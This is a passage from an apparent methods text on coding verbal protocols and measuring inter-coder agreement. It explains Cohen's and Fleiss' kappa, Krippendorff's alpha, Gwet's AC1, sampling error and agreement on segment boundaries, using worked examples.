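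This is especially harmful when the researcher wants to test the order of steps. Suppose a coder of the Hanoi protocol has no record of the person's hand movements and has to decide which move "and that goes on top" refers to. A coder who knows the model may choose the move it predicts. The protocol will then appear to support the model's sequence, although the coder relied on that sequence to assign the code.

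Van Someren and colleagues therefore recommend coders who have no stake in the result and know little about the purpose of the study. They also suggest cutting the protocols into pieces just large enough to code, and shuffling the pieces.

Software can enforce blind coding. CAPAS, a program from 2003, picks recorded segments at random from all the participants in a study and plays them one at a time. The coder types a code for each without being told who is speaking or which experimental condition the person was in. The recordings don't need to be transcribed. In a small informal trial, preparing and coding 20 short memory reports took about 8 minutes, compared with 21 minutes using a similar program that needed transcripts. However, a coder may recognize a voice, and the program suits reports of a few seconds better than long solutions, which are hard to code by ear.

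Local coding can lose meaning because people don't speak in self-contained pieces. One of Chi's students made a remark about the lungs that became clear only 14 sentences later. A coder who heard only that remark would have had to guess or leave it uncoded, and either would have misrepresented what the student understood. The manual for coding programmers has the same problem, since a coder can't tell whether a conclusion followed a line-by-line reading without looking at the lines before it.

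How much context coders should see depends on the research question. For a test of sequence, it makes sense to limit context and accept some uncodable segments, so that the codes don't depend on the order. For a study of what a student believes about the heart, the whole interview may be relevant, and a coder who ignores it will make avoidable mistakes. The researcher should decide on the amount beforehand and tell every coder, so that one doesn't read two lines back while another reads the whole page.

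### Codes from the skills behind a test item

A test developer usually wants to know whether students used the particular skills an item is supposed to measure, and general codes may not show this. For example, three of the four students who answered Leighton's cocoa item would fit her five-step model reasonably well because they had a plan and carried it out, even though one of them only estimated that the answer had to be above 30.

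If the item is supposed to measure exact reasoning about proportions, a test-taker who estimates is a problem, and the scheme needs codes that distinguish estimating from exact methods. The codes could be "scales the recipe," "finds the amount per person" and "rules out options by estimating." Someone then has to decide which of these count as the intended skill, preferably before reading any transcripts.

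In their study of architectural design problems, Katz and colleagues worked at this more specific level, with a list of skills for each problem. Their 71 percent match is a percentage of the verbalizations, so it can't show whether people used all the skills on the list. If a problem supposedly requires four skills and everyone talks about only one of them, the match could still be 100 percent. A developer would also want to know how many people showed any sign of using each skill.

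Codes can also come from a theory of learning. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) bases its codes on Winne and Hadwin's four-stage account of how learners manage their own work: they define the task, set goals and make plans, carry out the plans, and then reflect and adapt. For each stage, the researchers looked for behavior that would be noticeable in speech. They joined everything a student said between two logged actions, such as asking for a hint. Two coders then tried the scheme on 162 utterances. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches and equals 1 when coders agree completely. Kappa was 0.78 for processing, 0.90 for planning, 0.77 for enacting and 1.00 for errors. The coders then divided the remaining utterances between them.

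These figures are high, but the codes cover only the parts of each stage that students put into words. They also describe how students regulate their learning, so a test developer can't use them to determine whether a student had the knowledge a particular item requires.

### A borrowed scheme that had to be rebuilt

Researchers can save time by adopting an existing scheme, such as Alan Schoenfeld's episodes of mathematical problem solving, which *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) applies to language models. But a scheme that worked in one field may not work in another.

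In *A Frame Signature Matrix for Analysing and Comparing Interaction Design Behaviour*, Blyth, Schadewitz and colleagues (2012) asked 30 students in Botswana, working in pairs, to design a product that would help sick people take the right medicine at the right time. The students spoke Setswana or Kalanga, and translators produced English transcripts. The researchers based their coding on Donald Schön's cycle of design, which others had already applied to engineering. In this cycle, designers name the things they have to deal with, frame the problem, make moves within that frame and reflect on the result.

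Four coders tried the scheme and agreed poorly on naming, framing and moving, although reflecting was easier to spot. They wrote sharper definitions, which helped somewhat, but they still disagreed about when a new frame began. Comparisons caused much of this disagreement. One student proposed "something like a bracelet" that would vibrate for deaf patients and work like a mobile phone. The coders couldn't tell whether this opened a bracelet frame, a mobile phone frame or a frame about deaf patients, and the definition of a frame as "a focus for the discussion" fits all three.

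The researchers then added a grid for recording what each frame contained, including the goal, the users, the surroundings, the parts of the solution and any analogies. They also added a code for whether each analogy identified a problem, solved one or explained an idea. With these additions, coders classed the mobile phone as an explanation of how the device would work and the bracelet as a proposed solution, which therefore opened a new frame. The grid also showed that some changes of frame were larger than others. One pair went from a phone to a bracelet but kept the goal of reminding patients, whereas another pair gave up on reminders and decided to train patients instead.

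Blyth and colleagues say that the new approach made the coding more consistent and accurate, but they give no agreement figures from before or after the change, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was. They also built the grid from the same kind of transcripts they used to demonstrate it, and the demonstration covers only two pairs. The distinction between an analogy that explains and one that proposes a solution does remove an ambiguity in the bracelet example. Testing whether it would do the same for the other 13 pairs, or for the British students the researchers planned to study next, would require new transcripts and coders who had no part in designing the grid.

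## Measuring agreement between coders

Researchers usually test whether a coding scheme works for anyone besides its authors by having two people code the same segments independently and comparing the results. Suppose Anna and Ben each read the same 100 segments from students working on problems like the cocoa item. For each segment, they decide whether the student is calculating and, separately, whether the student is checking earlier work.

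| | Calculating? | Checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders answer yes | 40 | 2 |
| Only Anna answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ben answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both answer no | 40 | 78 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the percentage of segments where the two coders' answers match. It is 80 percent for both calculating and checking. But Anna and Ben each found 50 calculations and agreed on 40 of them, while each found 12 checks and agreed on only 2. A researcher studying when students check their work would get mostly different lists from the two coders.

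Geisler and Swarts, in *Achieving Reliability*, find percent agreement useful for tracking a team's progress from week to week because everyone understands it. They also point out that 90 percent agreement is much easier to reach with two categories than with ten. Coders who picked categories at random, with each equally likely, would agree half the time with two categories and a tenth of the time with ten.

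### Correcting for chance

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed subtracting the matches that two coders would get by luck. His kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement depends on how often each coder uses each code. Anna and Ben each answer yes to the calculating question for half the segments. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say yes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of segments and both would say no on another 25 percent, so expected agreement is 50 percent. Their actual agreement is 30 points higher, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.60. Each coder answers yes to the checking question for 12 percent of segments, so expected agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 79 percent. Their actual agreement is about 1 point higher, out of a possible 21, so kappa is 0.05.

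Kappa is 0 when coders do no better than luck and negative when they do worse.

Cohen assumed that each coder guesses according to their own habits, so with the same number of agreements, kappa can be higher when those habits differ. Geisler and Swarts reprint an example by Klaus Krippendorff, who works on content analysis, in which two coders sort 100 segments into categories A, B and C and agree on 46. In one version the 54 disagreements are spread evenly and kappa is 0.19. In the other, all the disagreements run in the same direction, so that one coder uses category A 48 times and the other only 12 times. Kappa rises to 0.26, because coders with different habits would match less often by luck. Most people would say the coders in the second version have a worse problem, since they don't agree on how common category A is.

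The alternative is to assume that everyone guesses from one common pool. William Scott did this for two coders in 1955 with a coefficient called pi, and Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger groups in 1971. A study with four coders, like the one of design students in Botswana, needs a measure of this sort. For each segment, Fleiss took the proportion of pairs of coders who agree. If two of three coders say yes and one says no, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the segment scores 1/3. In general, if *n* coders read a segment and *n<sub>j</sub>* of them choose category *j*, the score is

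Σ *n<sub>j</sub>*(*n<sub>j</sub>* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

The observed agreement is the average of these scores. The expected agreement is Σ *p<sub>j</sub>*², where *p<sub>j</sub>* is category *j*'s share of all the codes that all the coders assigned. Both values then go into Cohen's formula. *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* points out that with two coders, Fleiss' kappa gives Scott's pi, so despite its name it isn't an extension of Cohen's kappa.

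Krippendorff also pools the codes, but he counts disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Anna and Ben assigned 200 codes between them on the checking question, 24 yes and 176 no. If someone drew two of these codes at random, the chance of getting one yes and one no would be 2 × 24 × 176 / (200 × 199), or 0.212. Anna and Ben disagreed on 0.20 of the segments, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.212, or about 0.06. In Krippendorff's example, alpha is 0.19 in both versions, because pooling the codes ignores which coder assigned them.

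Alpha also works with any number of coders, and not every coder has to code every segment. Researchers can count some disagreements as worse than others, which suits a scale such as Leighton's, where ratings of 0 and 2 are further apart than ratings of 1 and 2. Weighted kappa does the same for two coders.

The choice of coefficient often matters little. In a worked example with 16 segments and four categories, Geisler and Swarts get 0.83 for both kappa and alpha. They advise comparing how often each coder used each code, and reporting alpha when these totals differ and the two coefficients diverge. Comparing the totals is useful in any case, because a coder who uses "miscellaneous" whenever they are unsure will show up in them.

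### When a code is rare

In the example, each coder labels 12 percent of segments as checks, but many codes are rarer. Eagan, Brohinsky and colleagues report in *Testing the Reliability of Inter-Rater Reliability* (2020) that nearly three-quarters of the codes their lab uses on conversations apply to fewer than 10 percent of segments.

van Someren and colleagues give an extreme case. Two coders assign code A to the same 99 of 100 segments, and one of them assigns B to the last. They agree 99 percent of the time and kappa is exactly 0. Van Someren and colleagues think this is right, since the one segment that wasn't routine is the one on which the coders differed.

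Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti objected to such results in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). They called it a paradox that two pairs of coders could have the same high percent agreement but very different kappas only because one code was more common in one set of data. The expected agreement of 79 percent on checking is calculated as if Anna and Ben might have been guessing on every segment. But when a student says "sixty divided by four, fifteen," neither of them has to guess that this isn't a check. On this view, kappa discounts agreement that wasn't due to chance.

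The statistician Kilem Gwet built this objection into a coefficient called AC1. He assumed that coders guess only on the segments they find hard, so expected agreement should be low when nearly every segment is clearly a no. With two categories, expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average proportion of yes codes. For the checking code, expected agreement is 21 percent and AC1 is 0.75.

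| Measure | Calculating | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on the yes codes | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on the no codes | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Krippendorff replied to critics of this kind in *A Dissenting View on So-Called Paradoxes of Reliability Coefficients* (2013), arguing that coders who nearly always choose the same category provide hardly any evidence that they can tell the categories apart. The checking codes support his argument. Anna and Ben both coded yes for 2 segments, compared with an average of 1.4 if each had assigned 12 yeses at random over the 100 segments.

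The last two rows of the table show agreement separately for yes and no codes. Anna and Ben gave 24 yes codes for checking, and 4 of these (2 segments, counted once for each coder) had a matching yes, so agreement on the yes codes is 4/24, or 0.17. The no codes match 156 times out of 176. In a companion article, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting both figures. Agreement on the yes codes equals the F statistic, a common measure in machine learning, which Eagan and colleagues include among the measures they test. This figure isn't corrected for luck, which alone would produce about 0.12 here.

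The critics' best point is that kappa changes with how common a code is, even when the coders' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two coders each get 90 percent of segments right and make their mistakes independently. If half of 1,000 segments are really checks, the coders agree on 82 percent and kappa is 0.64. If only 50 are checks, they still agree on 82 percent, but kappa drops to 0.25. So a higher kappa in one study doesn't by itself show that its coders were better.

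However, the codes are less trustworthy when checks are rare. If half of the 1,000 segments are checks, each coder marks 500 segments as checks and is right about 450. If only 50 are checks, each coder marks 140 and is right about only 45, because the 950 other segments produce 95 false alarms. Anyone who then counts or compares the checks will mostly be working with mistakes. Kappa is a poor measure of the coders' ability here, but its low value correctly indicates that the data are unreliable, which is usually what a reader needs to know.

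A near-zero kappa on a rare code can also mean there were too few examples to judge. The remedy is to collect more segments where the code might apply, and to print the full table of matches and mismatches so readers can compute whichever coefficient they prefer.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many articles describe a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial." The label comes from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 divided the scale into steps of 0.20 (slight, fair, moderate, substantial, almost perfect). They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis.

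Krippendorff sets stricter thresholds. He asks for an alpha of at least 0.80 and would draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These thresholds go back to a 1969 study of violence on television, in which he and his colleagues had to decide which variables were reliable enough to report.

Other authors set different thresholds. Van Someren and colleagues want kappa above 0.70 and would otherwise improve the scheme. Geisler and Swarts aim for 0.80 but accept 0.75 for very difficult schemes. Eagan and colleagues note that researchers often use 0.65 and that Cohen gave no justification for it. Robillard and Labelle, in *A Simulation Approach to Validate Models Derived from Observational Studies*, had two coders label what software engineers said in review meetings. They report a kappa of 0.68 as good agreement, although it falls below van Someren and colleagues'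 threshold. They also report 0.83 for the same codes on a different index, so readers can't interpret a score of 0.83 without knowing which coefficient it is.

A small slip in van Someren and colleagues' book shows how little can separate a pass from a fail. Their larger worked example has two coders and 98 segments, with these results:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
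| **B** | 1 | 48 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

They count 81 matches along the diagonal, which gives 83 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.72, just above their cut-off. The diagonal adds up to 78, which gives 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.67. The scheme therefore falls below their cut-off, although the quality of the coding is no different at 0.67 than at 0.72.

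The table is more useful than either number because it shows where the coders disagreed. Of the 20 disagreements, 13 are between B and C, and in 11 of those the same coder chose B. Either the definitions of B and C need work or one coder has misunderstood them. If the researchers merged the two categories, kappa would rise to 0.78. Merging would be sensible if the research question didn't depend on the difference between B and C, but otherwise it would only avoid the problem.

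Chi's rule of thumb, which doesn't use coefficients, is to look for new categories if two coders agree on less than 80 percent of the segments. This is good advice because it treats low agreement as a fault in the scheme, whereas many researchers would train the coders more. But it uses percent agreement, so Anna and Ben's checking codes would barely pass, even though they matched on only 2 of 22 suspected checks.

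How much agreement a study needs depends on what the researcher plans to do with the codes. Random disagreement tends to blur differences between groups. The threefold gap in inferences that Chi found between two groups of students using coarse coding would probably still show up if the coding were fairly noisy, but a gap of 10 percent might not. Eagan and colleagues similarly say that researchers should establish whether the coding is reliable enough for a specific analysis.

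### Training, independent coding and adjudication

Geisler and Swarts recommend giving the second coder a coding scheme that fits on one page, or two at most, and stays in view. The researcher hides the existing codes and spends about 15 minutes going through the scheme and a small practice set with the coder. A session should last no more than an hour and a half. The researcher can answer questions about procedure but shouldn't add to the scheme's explanation of how to apply a code, because the exercise is meant to test the written scheme.

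In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, written for users of a text-coding program, Krippendorff wants coders to work only from identical written instructions, without discussing the task with one another. Choosing coders who are close acquaintances, training them thoroughly without documenting the training, or letting them settle doubts by consensus will raise agreement. But the figure will then describe that particular group, and another team with the same instructions may not match it.

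A coding scheme rarely works the first time. Geisler and Swarts expect two to four rounds of coding and revision, with new segments each time so that the coders can't rely on remembering the right answers. They suggest a teammate as second coder during these rounds, because arguing about cases improves the definitions. For the final round they recommend a second coder who had no part in developing the scheme, and they would report only that round's agreement. If a study describes "several rounds of discussion" followed by a kappa of 0.85, readers should check whether the same two people took part throughout.

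After coding independently, the coders compute agreement and then adjudicate, settling their disagreements by discussion or by asking another coder to decide. They compute agreement first because adjudication removes the disagreements that the coefficient is supposed to measure. Eagan and colleagues observe that when two people code an entire data set, researchers more often have them talk until they reach 100 percent agreement than report their initial agreement. The 100 percent figure does not measure how consistently they coded independently.

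Adjudicated codes are probably better than either coder's own, since discussion catches slips, but the original kappa doesn't measure their reliability. Measuring it would require a second pair of coders to code and adjudicate the same segments, so that the researcher could compare the two sets of adjudicated codes. Few studies have the resources for this. Adjudicated codes may also reflect the views of whichever coder argues more forcefully.

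Some segments will be impossible to code, especially when coders see little of the surrounding text. Suppose Anna and Ben had started with 120 segments, and one or both of them marked 20 as uncodable. On the remaining 100, they agree about calculating in 80 cases. Leaving out the 20 gives 80 percent agreement, and counting them all as disagreements gives 67 percent. If both coders marked the same 15 segments as uncodable, and the researcher counts those as matches and the other 5 as disagreements, the figure is 79 percent. A report should give both the number of uncodable segments and the agreement on the rest.

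Coders tend to skip the hard segments, so the uncoded segments are unlikely to be a random selection, and agreement on the rest will usually make the scheme look better than it is. In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) tested versions of Cohen's kappa for cases where one or both coders gave no code, with both random and non-random gaps. Geisler and Swarts warn that the spreadsheet formula they use to compare two columns of codes counts two blank cells as a match, which can inflate agreement further.

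Very easy segments inflate agreement too. Van Someren and colleagues advise leaving out passages where the person only reads the problem aloud or talks about something else. If Anna and Ben had coded another 100 segments of students reading the question, and both had recognized every one, their agreement would have risen from 80 to 90 percent and their kappa from 0.60 to 0.84, even though they would be no better at recognizing a calculation.

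Not every researcher thinks coders should converge. Geisler and Swarts quote the sociologist Kathy Charmaz, who thinks a team should examine its differences for new insights rather than simply dismiss the code that differs. Some phenomena are also hard to judge from a transcript. Almost anyone can recognize when a speaker names an author, but perhaps only the speaker knows whether they are lying. These are good reasons to expect lower agreement on some codes, but low agreement is still a problem if researchers then count the codes and compare groups, because the counts will depend on who did the coding.

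### Double-coding a sample

Two people rarely code everything, because coding by hand is slow. Usually, two coders code the same sample, and if their agreement passes a cut-off, one of them codes the rest. In *Can We Rely on IRR?* (2017), Eagan, Rogers and colleagues reviewed research on computer-supported learning and found that more than 97 percent of the articles seemed to follow this procedure. Geisler and Swarts suggest a final sample of at least 10 percent of the data, or closer to 25 percent when there isn't much.

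A kappa from a sample is only an estimate of the kappa that two coders would get on the whole set. For a common code, a reasonable approximation to its standard error is

√(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of segments) / (1 − expected agreement)

For Anna and Ben's calculating codes, the standard error is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, or from "moderate" to well into "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. With 400 segments and the same proportions, it would run from 0.52 to 0.68. For the checking codes the approximation is poor, and a fuller formula published by Fleiss, Cohen and Brian Everitt in 1969 gives about −0.17 to 0.27. Even that interval is rough, because both coders said yes to only two segments. Researchers who use Fleiss' kappa have to be careful with software output, since the widely used standard error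 applies only to testing whether kappa is zero, and showing that coders agree more often than chance would predict is a weak result.

A 10 percent sample may contain very few of the segments that matter to the study. If a study has 1,000 segments and 5 percent of them are checks, the sample will have about five checks, and the coding of a single check could decide whether a coder passes or fails.

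Eagan and colleagues tested the sampling procedure by simulation in 2017. They generated sets of 10,000 segments in which two simulated coders applied a yes/no code, with a true kappa between 0.30 and 1.00. They then drew a random sample from each set, computed its kappa, and counted an error if that kappa passed a cut-off of 0.65 when the true kappa was below it. They repeated this 12,000 times for each of 42 combinations of sample size and code frequency. The error rate was above 5 percent in 38 of the combinations.

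| Segments coded yes | Sample of 80 | Sample of 200 | Sample of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 37% | 36% | 20% |
| 5 percent | 28% | 18% | 7% |
| 20 percent | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| 50 percent | 10% | 6% | 3% |

The 2020 study found the same problem with other measures, including the F statistic. Its simulations used codes that applied to 5 or 10 percent of segments. For a code that applied to 5 percent of segments and a cut-off of 0.70, the error rate for kappa was 24 percent with a sample of 80 segments and fell below 5 percent only at 2,000.

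These percentages are error rates, which Eagan and colleagues define in the 2020 paper as the proportion of *passing* samples whose true agreement was below the cut-off. The rate therefore depends on how many poor schemes were in the simulation, where true kappas started at 0.30. A team that has already revised its scheme through four rounds is less likely to have a true kappa near 0.30, so fewer of its passes would be false.

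In *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, He, Baker and colleagues argue that the test is too strict in another way. With a cut-off of 0.70, it counts a sample kappa of 0.71 as an error whether the true kappa is 0.69 or 0.30. They would rather know how often a scheme passes when its true kappa is clearly below the cut-off. To find out, they simulated a million segments at a time, with the true kappa set at fixed distances below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.65 and a sample of 200, a scheme passed 18 percent of the time if its true kappa was 0.60, 4 percent if it was 0.55, and almost never if it was 0.45. They conclude that the sample sizes researchers already use are often good enough, particularly with a higher cut-off.

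The objection about near misses is fair, since the cut-offs are conventions. But He and colleagues built their simulated data by adding matching yeses and matching noes in roughly equal numbers, so their code applies to about half the segments. When a code was that common, Eagan and colleagues found an error rate of 6 percent for a sample of 200. The two groups disagree more about what counts as an error than about how kappa behaves, and a sample of 200 is probably fine for calculations. Neither study gives much reason to trust counts of a rare code when 200 segments have been double-coded.

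Eagan and colleagues recommend a test called Shaffer's rho, named after a member of the group, David Williamson Shaffer. A computer generates many sets of codes that have the same code frequency as the real data but a true agreement below the cut-off. It samples each set in the way the researcher sampled the real data, and rho is the proportion of these samples that show at least as much agreement as the real one. If rho is under 0.05, a scheme below the cut-off would be unlikely to produce agreement that high. Researchers can also include extra segments where a rare code is likely to occur, which greatly reduces the coding needed. An ordinary kappa from such a sample would be misleading, because the code would be more common in the sample than in the full data.

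Testing agreement on a sample doesn't remove the risk of having one person code the rest. In Krippendorff's lopsided example, one coder uses category A 48 times and the other 12 times, so the final count would differ fourfold depending on who continued. A coder may also become stricter or more generous over several weeks, and recoding some early segments at the end will reveal this. Splitting the remaining transcripts between two coders doesn't remove their different habits, but it lets the researcher see them, provided each coder gets transcripts from every group in the study. If Anna codes all the strong students and Ben all the weak ones, a difference between coders will look like a difference between students.

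Robillard and Labelle suggest estimating how disagreement between coders affects the result. They had used one coder's work to model how review meetings unfold, such as whether an evaluation tends to follow a justification. Another coder with acceptable agreement might have produced a different model, so they measured how the two coders differed on one session, had a computer generate many more codings with the same amount of variation, and rebuilt the model from each. The patterns that appear in nearly all the rebuilt models don't depend on who did the coding. The method assumes that the one session is typical of the rest, and it can reproduce only the kinds of disagreement that those two coders had.

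## Measuring agreement on segment boundaries

Kappa and alpha for codes compare the labels two coders give each segment, so both coders must work from the same segments. Anna and Ben worked from 100 segments that someone else had cut, so their 80 percent agreement on calculating doesn't show that they would have cut the transcripts in the same places. Another team could cut the same transcripts into 60 segments, agree just as well on the codes, and report a different percentage of checks.

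Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, thinks researchers have neglected this problem largely because they lacked a suitable measure. Comparing totals can also hide it, because disagreements about single acts tend to cancel out. Mann, Carlisle and colleagues (1977), in *An Assessment of Reliability of Dialogue-Annotation Instructions*, mention that Bales reported reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.95 in 1951 for the number of acts of each kind that each person performed in a group meeting. Such totals may be all a researcher needs, but Mann and colleagues wanted to know whether observers had picked out the same requests in a dialogue. They argue that a reliability score should fall when observers disagree about whether a request is there, and fall again when those who found it disagree about its type.

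### One near miss in ten sentences

Suppose Anna and Ben each divide a transcript of ten sentences. Anna starts a new segment after sentences 3 and 6, and Ben after 4 and 6. Each has three segments, and they disagree only about whether sentence 4 belongs in the first or the second.

Harold Guetzkow's U, from 1950, compares only the number of segments. It is the difference between the two coders' totals divided by their sum, here (3 − 3)/(3 + 3) = 0, which means no disagreement about the number. U would also be 0 if Ben had cut after sentences 1 and 9. It quickly shows whether one coder cuts more finely than the other but, as Krippendorff says, does not show what the coders counted.

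Kappa can measure agreement on boundaries if the analyst codes each gap between sentences as "cut" or "no cut." Anna and Ben both cut at one of the nine gaps and both leave six alone, so they agree on 7 of 9, or 78 percent. Chance agreement is 65 percent, and kappa is 0.36. The dispute over sentence 4 counts as two disagreements, because each of them cut at a gap where the other did not. Kappa would be the same if Ben had cut after sentence 9 instead of sentence 4.

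Kappa also depends on which gaps the analyst counts as possible boundaries. If each sentence has ten words and the analyst counts every gap between words, there are 99 gaps and kappa rises to 0.49, although the coders' cuts are the same. The rise comes from the added gaps where both coders obviously agree not to cut. Carletta, Isard and colleagues (1997) warn about this effect in *The Reliability of a Dialogue Structure Coding Scheme*.

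### Weighing the overlap

Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing (picking out the units) compares whole segments rather than boundaries. The formula is still one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but disagreement is now measured as a length. The analyst takes every pair of overlapping segments, one from each coder, and counts the sentences that belong to only one of the two.

| Anna's segment | Ben's segment | Sentences in only one of them |
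|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1–4 | 1 |
| 4–6 | 1–4 | 5 |
| 4–6 | 5–6 | 1 |
| 7–10 | 7–10 | 0 |

The observed disagreement is the average, 7/4 = 1.75. The expected disagreement is the average that would result if segments of these lengths slid past one another at random. When the coders mark segments without sorting them into categories, it equals the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. Anna's segments are 3, 3 and 4 sentences long and Ben's are 4, 2 and 4, which gives 70/20 = 3.5. Alpha is 1 − 1.75/3.5 = 0.50.

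The next table keeps Anna's cuts after 3 and 6 and changes Ben's.

| Ben cuts after | Guetzkow's U | Kappa over nine gaps | Alpha for unitizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 6 and 9 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 4 and 7 | 0 | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| 1 and 9 | 0 | −0.29 | 0.08 |

Alpha distinguishes near misses from large ones, which kappa can't do, but a near miss still lowers alpha more than one might expect. Most of the disagreement in the example (5 of the 7 sentences) arises because Anna's second segment shares sentence 4 with Ben's first. If Ben had cut just one word after Anna, the two segments would still share that word, and alpha would rise only to 0.55.

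Alpha works better when coders mark separate passages and leave the rest blank. If Anna had marked only sentences 1 to 3 as relevant and Ben only sentences 1 to 4, alpha would be 0.72. If their passages had differed by one word, it would be 0.97.

Krippendorff has also changed the formula. The version in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (Krippendorff, 2004) squares the lengths that don't match and gives 0.53 for the ten sentences. He later published a simpler version but withdrew it after a French research group found that it was insensitive to some differences. Researchers who report "alpha for unitizing" should therefore state which version they used.

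Other measures compare the cuts themselves but give partial credit. *Automatically Segmenting Oral History Transcripts* (2015) uses one that gives a matching boundary one, a miss zero, and a near miss a score in between that depends on the distance. The ten sentences would score between 0.5 and 1. The analyst has to decide how far apart two boundaries can be and still count as a near miss, and allowing a larger distance will raise the score.

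### Boundaries and codes in the same dialogues

Carletta and colleagues measured agreement on boundaries separately from agreement on codes. In their dialogues, one person had a map showing a route and described the route to a partner whose map was slightly different. Four coders divided four dialogues into moves and gave each move one of 12 codes. A move is a stretch of talk with one purpose, such as giving an instruction, asking for confirmation or answering yes. Kappa was 0.92 for the boundaries, calculated over 4,079 gaps between words, and 0.83 for the codes.

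Since kappa over word gaps can overstate agreement, Carletta and colleagues also measured agreement only at places where at least one coder had marked a boundary. Pairs of coders agreed at 89 percent of these places. By the same measure, Anna and Ben agreed at one place in three in their ten sentences.

The agreement figure for move types is probably somewhat too high. Carletta and colleagues could calculate it only for the 563 moves whose boundaries all four coders had agreed on. A new move began about every 5.7 words, so each coder must have marked roughly 700 moves, and about a fifth of them were excluded. The excluded moves were probably harder to classify, since many of the boundary disputes concerned an "okay" or "right" that some coders treated as a separate move, or replies that some coders split when the speaker added unrequested information.

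Several things may have made these boundaries easy to agree on. In a conversation, a change of speaker often marks the start of a new move, a cue that is missing when one person thinks aloud alone. The moves were also short and defined by what an utterance does, so coders rarely had to guess at a speaker's plans. These coders had already worked on many of the dialogues, could listen to the recordings and had talked with the people who developed the scheme. The 0.92 figure describes that group, and Carletta and colleagues admit that contact with the developers makes it harder to say what the coders agreed on.

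The same project shows how much the size and definition of the unit can matter. Carletta and colleagues also had four newcomers and the developer of the instructions mark transactions, the longer stretches in which the pair deals with one section of the route. The coders reached a kappa of only 0.59 on where these began. That figure treats only the gaps between moves as possible boundaries, but counting every gap between words would raise it only to about 0.63. One coder marked far fewer transactions than the others because he thought the speakers were planning further ahead. Since the newcomers worked from written instructions, without the recordings, we can't attribute the whole drop from 0.92 to the unit.

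An intermediate unit, the conversational game, consists of an opening, such as a question, and everything that follows until the opening has served its purpose. The experienced coders agreed on 70 percent of the places where games began. When the most experienced of them recoded a dialogue two months later, she agreed with herself on 90 percent. She was apparently following rules that weren't in the written scheme, and Carletta and colleagues suggest improving the scheme by adding them.

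### Fixing the boundaries, or doing without them

The most direct way to improve agreement is to write rules that leave less to judgment. *Developing a Guideline for the Labovian-Structural Analysis of Oral Narratives in Japanese* (2026) tests rules for dividing spoken stories into clauses. Turning one annotator's segmentation into another's took an average of 13 edits (adding, removing or shifting a boundary) per 100 possible boundaries, compared with 85 for random segmentations with the same number of boundaries. The random segmentations also reached 0.30 on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, so a score of 0.40 on that measure would be only 0.10 better than random.

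Rules can also create agreement on the wrong units. Mann and colleagues note that researchers can raise reliability by fixing the units arbitrarily, for instance as time intervals. Krippendorff gives the example of cutting radio talk shows every 30 seconds, which may separate a question from its answer. Coders would all agree on the boundaries but could not code the pieces properly.

In a 1986 study, Greene and Cappella got very good agreement on dividing monologues into ideas, but they had told coders that most segments contain two or three clauses. Carletta and colleagues point out that even such mild guidance may weaken the influence of the real criteria, because coders can start cutting to the expected length. They preferred to clarify particular cases, such as whether "Do you have the swamp?" opens a new transaction when the speaker is about to use the swamp in a direction.

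A team can also settle the segments before anyone codes. In *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, Campbell, Quincy and colleagues standardize the units of text first, then improve the coding scheme until agreement on the codes is acceptable. This makes the codes easy to compare and allows units that take judgment to identify, which a mechanical rule would miss. However, kappa then measures agreement only on the codes. If the team agreed on the segments by discussion, nobody knows whether another team would have produced the same ones. To address this, two people can segment a sample independently before the discussion and report how well they agreed, just as coders calculate kappa before adjudication.

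The remaining option is to let coders mark whatever passages they find relevant and measure agreement on position and code together. Krippendorff's 2004 paper gives an example in which two coders mark passages under two codes. Under one code their passages coincide, and alpha is 1.00. Under the other, one coder marks two passages and the other marks three, and alpha is 0.73. The combined alpha of 0.86 would pass his threshold of 0.80, but the second code alone would not, so researchers should report alpha for each code. To calculate another coefficient, gamma, researchers find the best match between the two coders' segments, then count differences in position and label, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026) explains.

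Free marking suits research in which passages on a topic are scattered and vary in length. It also gives coders the most room to differ, and if the score is low, the researcher needs to know whether they disagreed about where the passages were or what to call them. Krippendorff suggests calculating alpha with and without the categories. In one of his examples, alpha is 0.49 with the categories and 0.52 without them, so the coders disagreed mostly about where the passages were, and better category definitions would help little.

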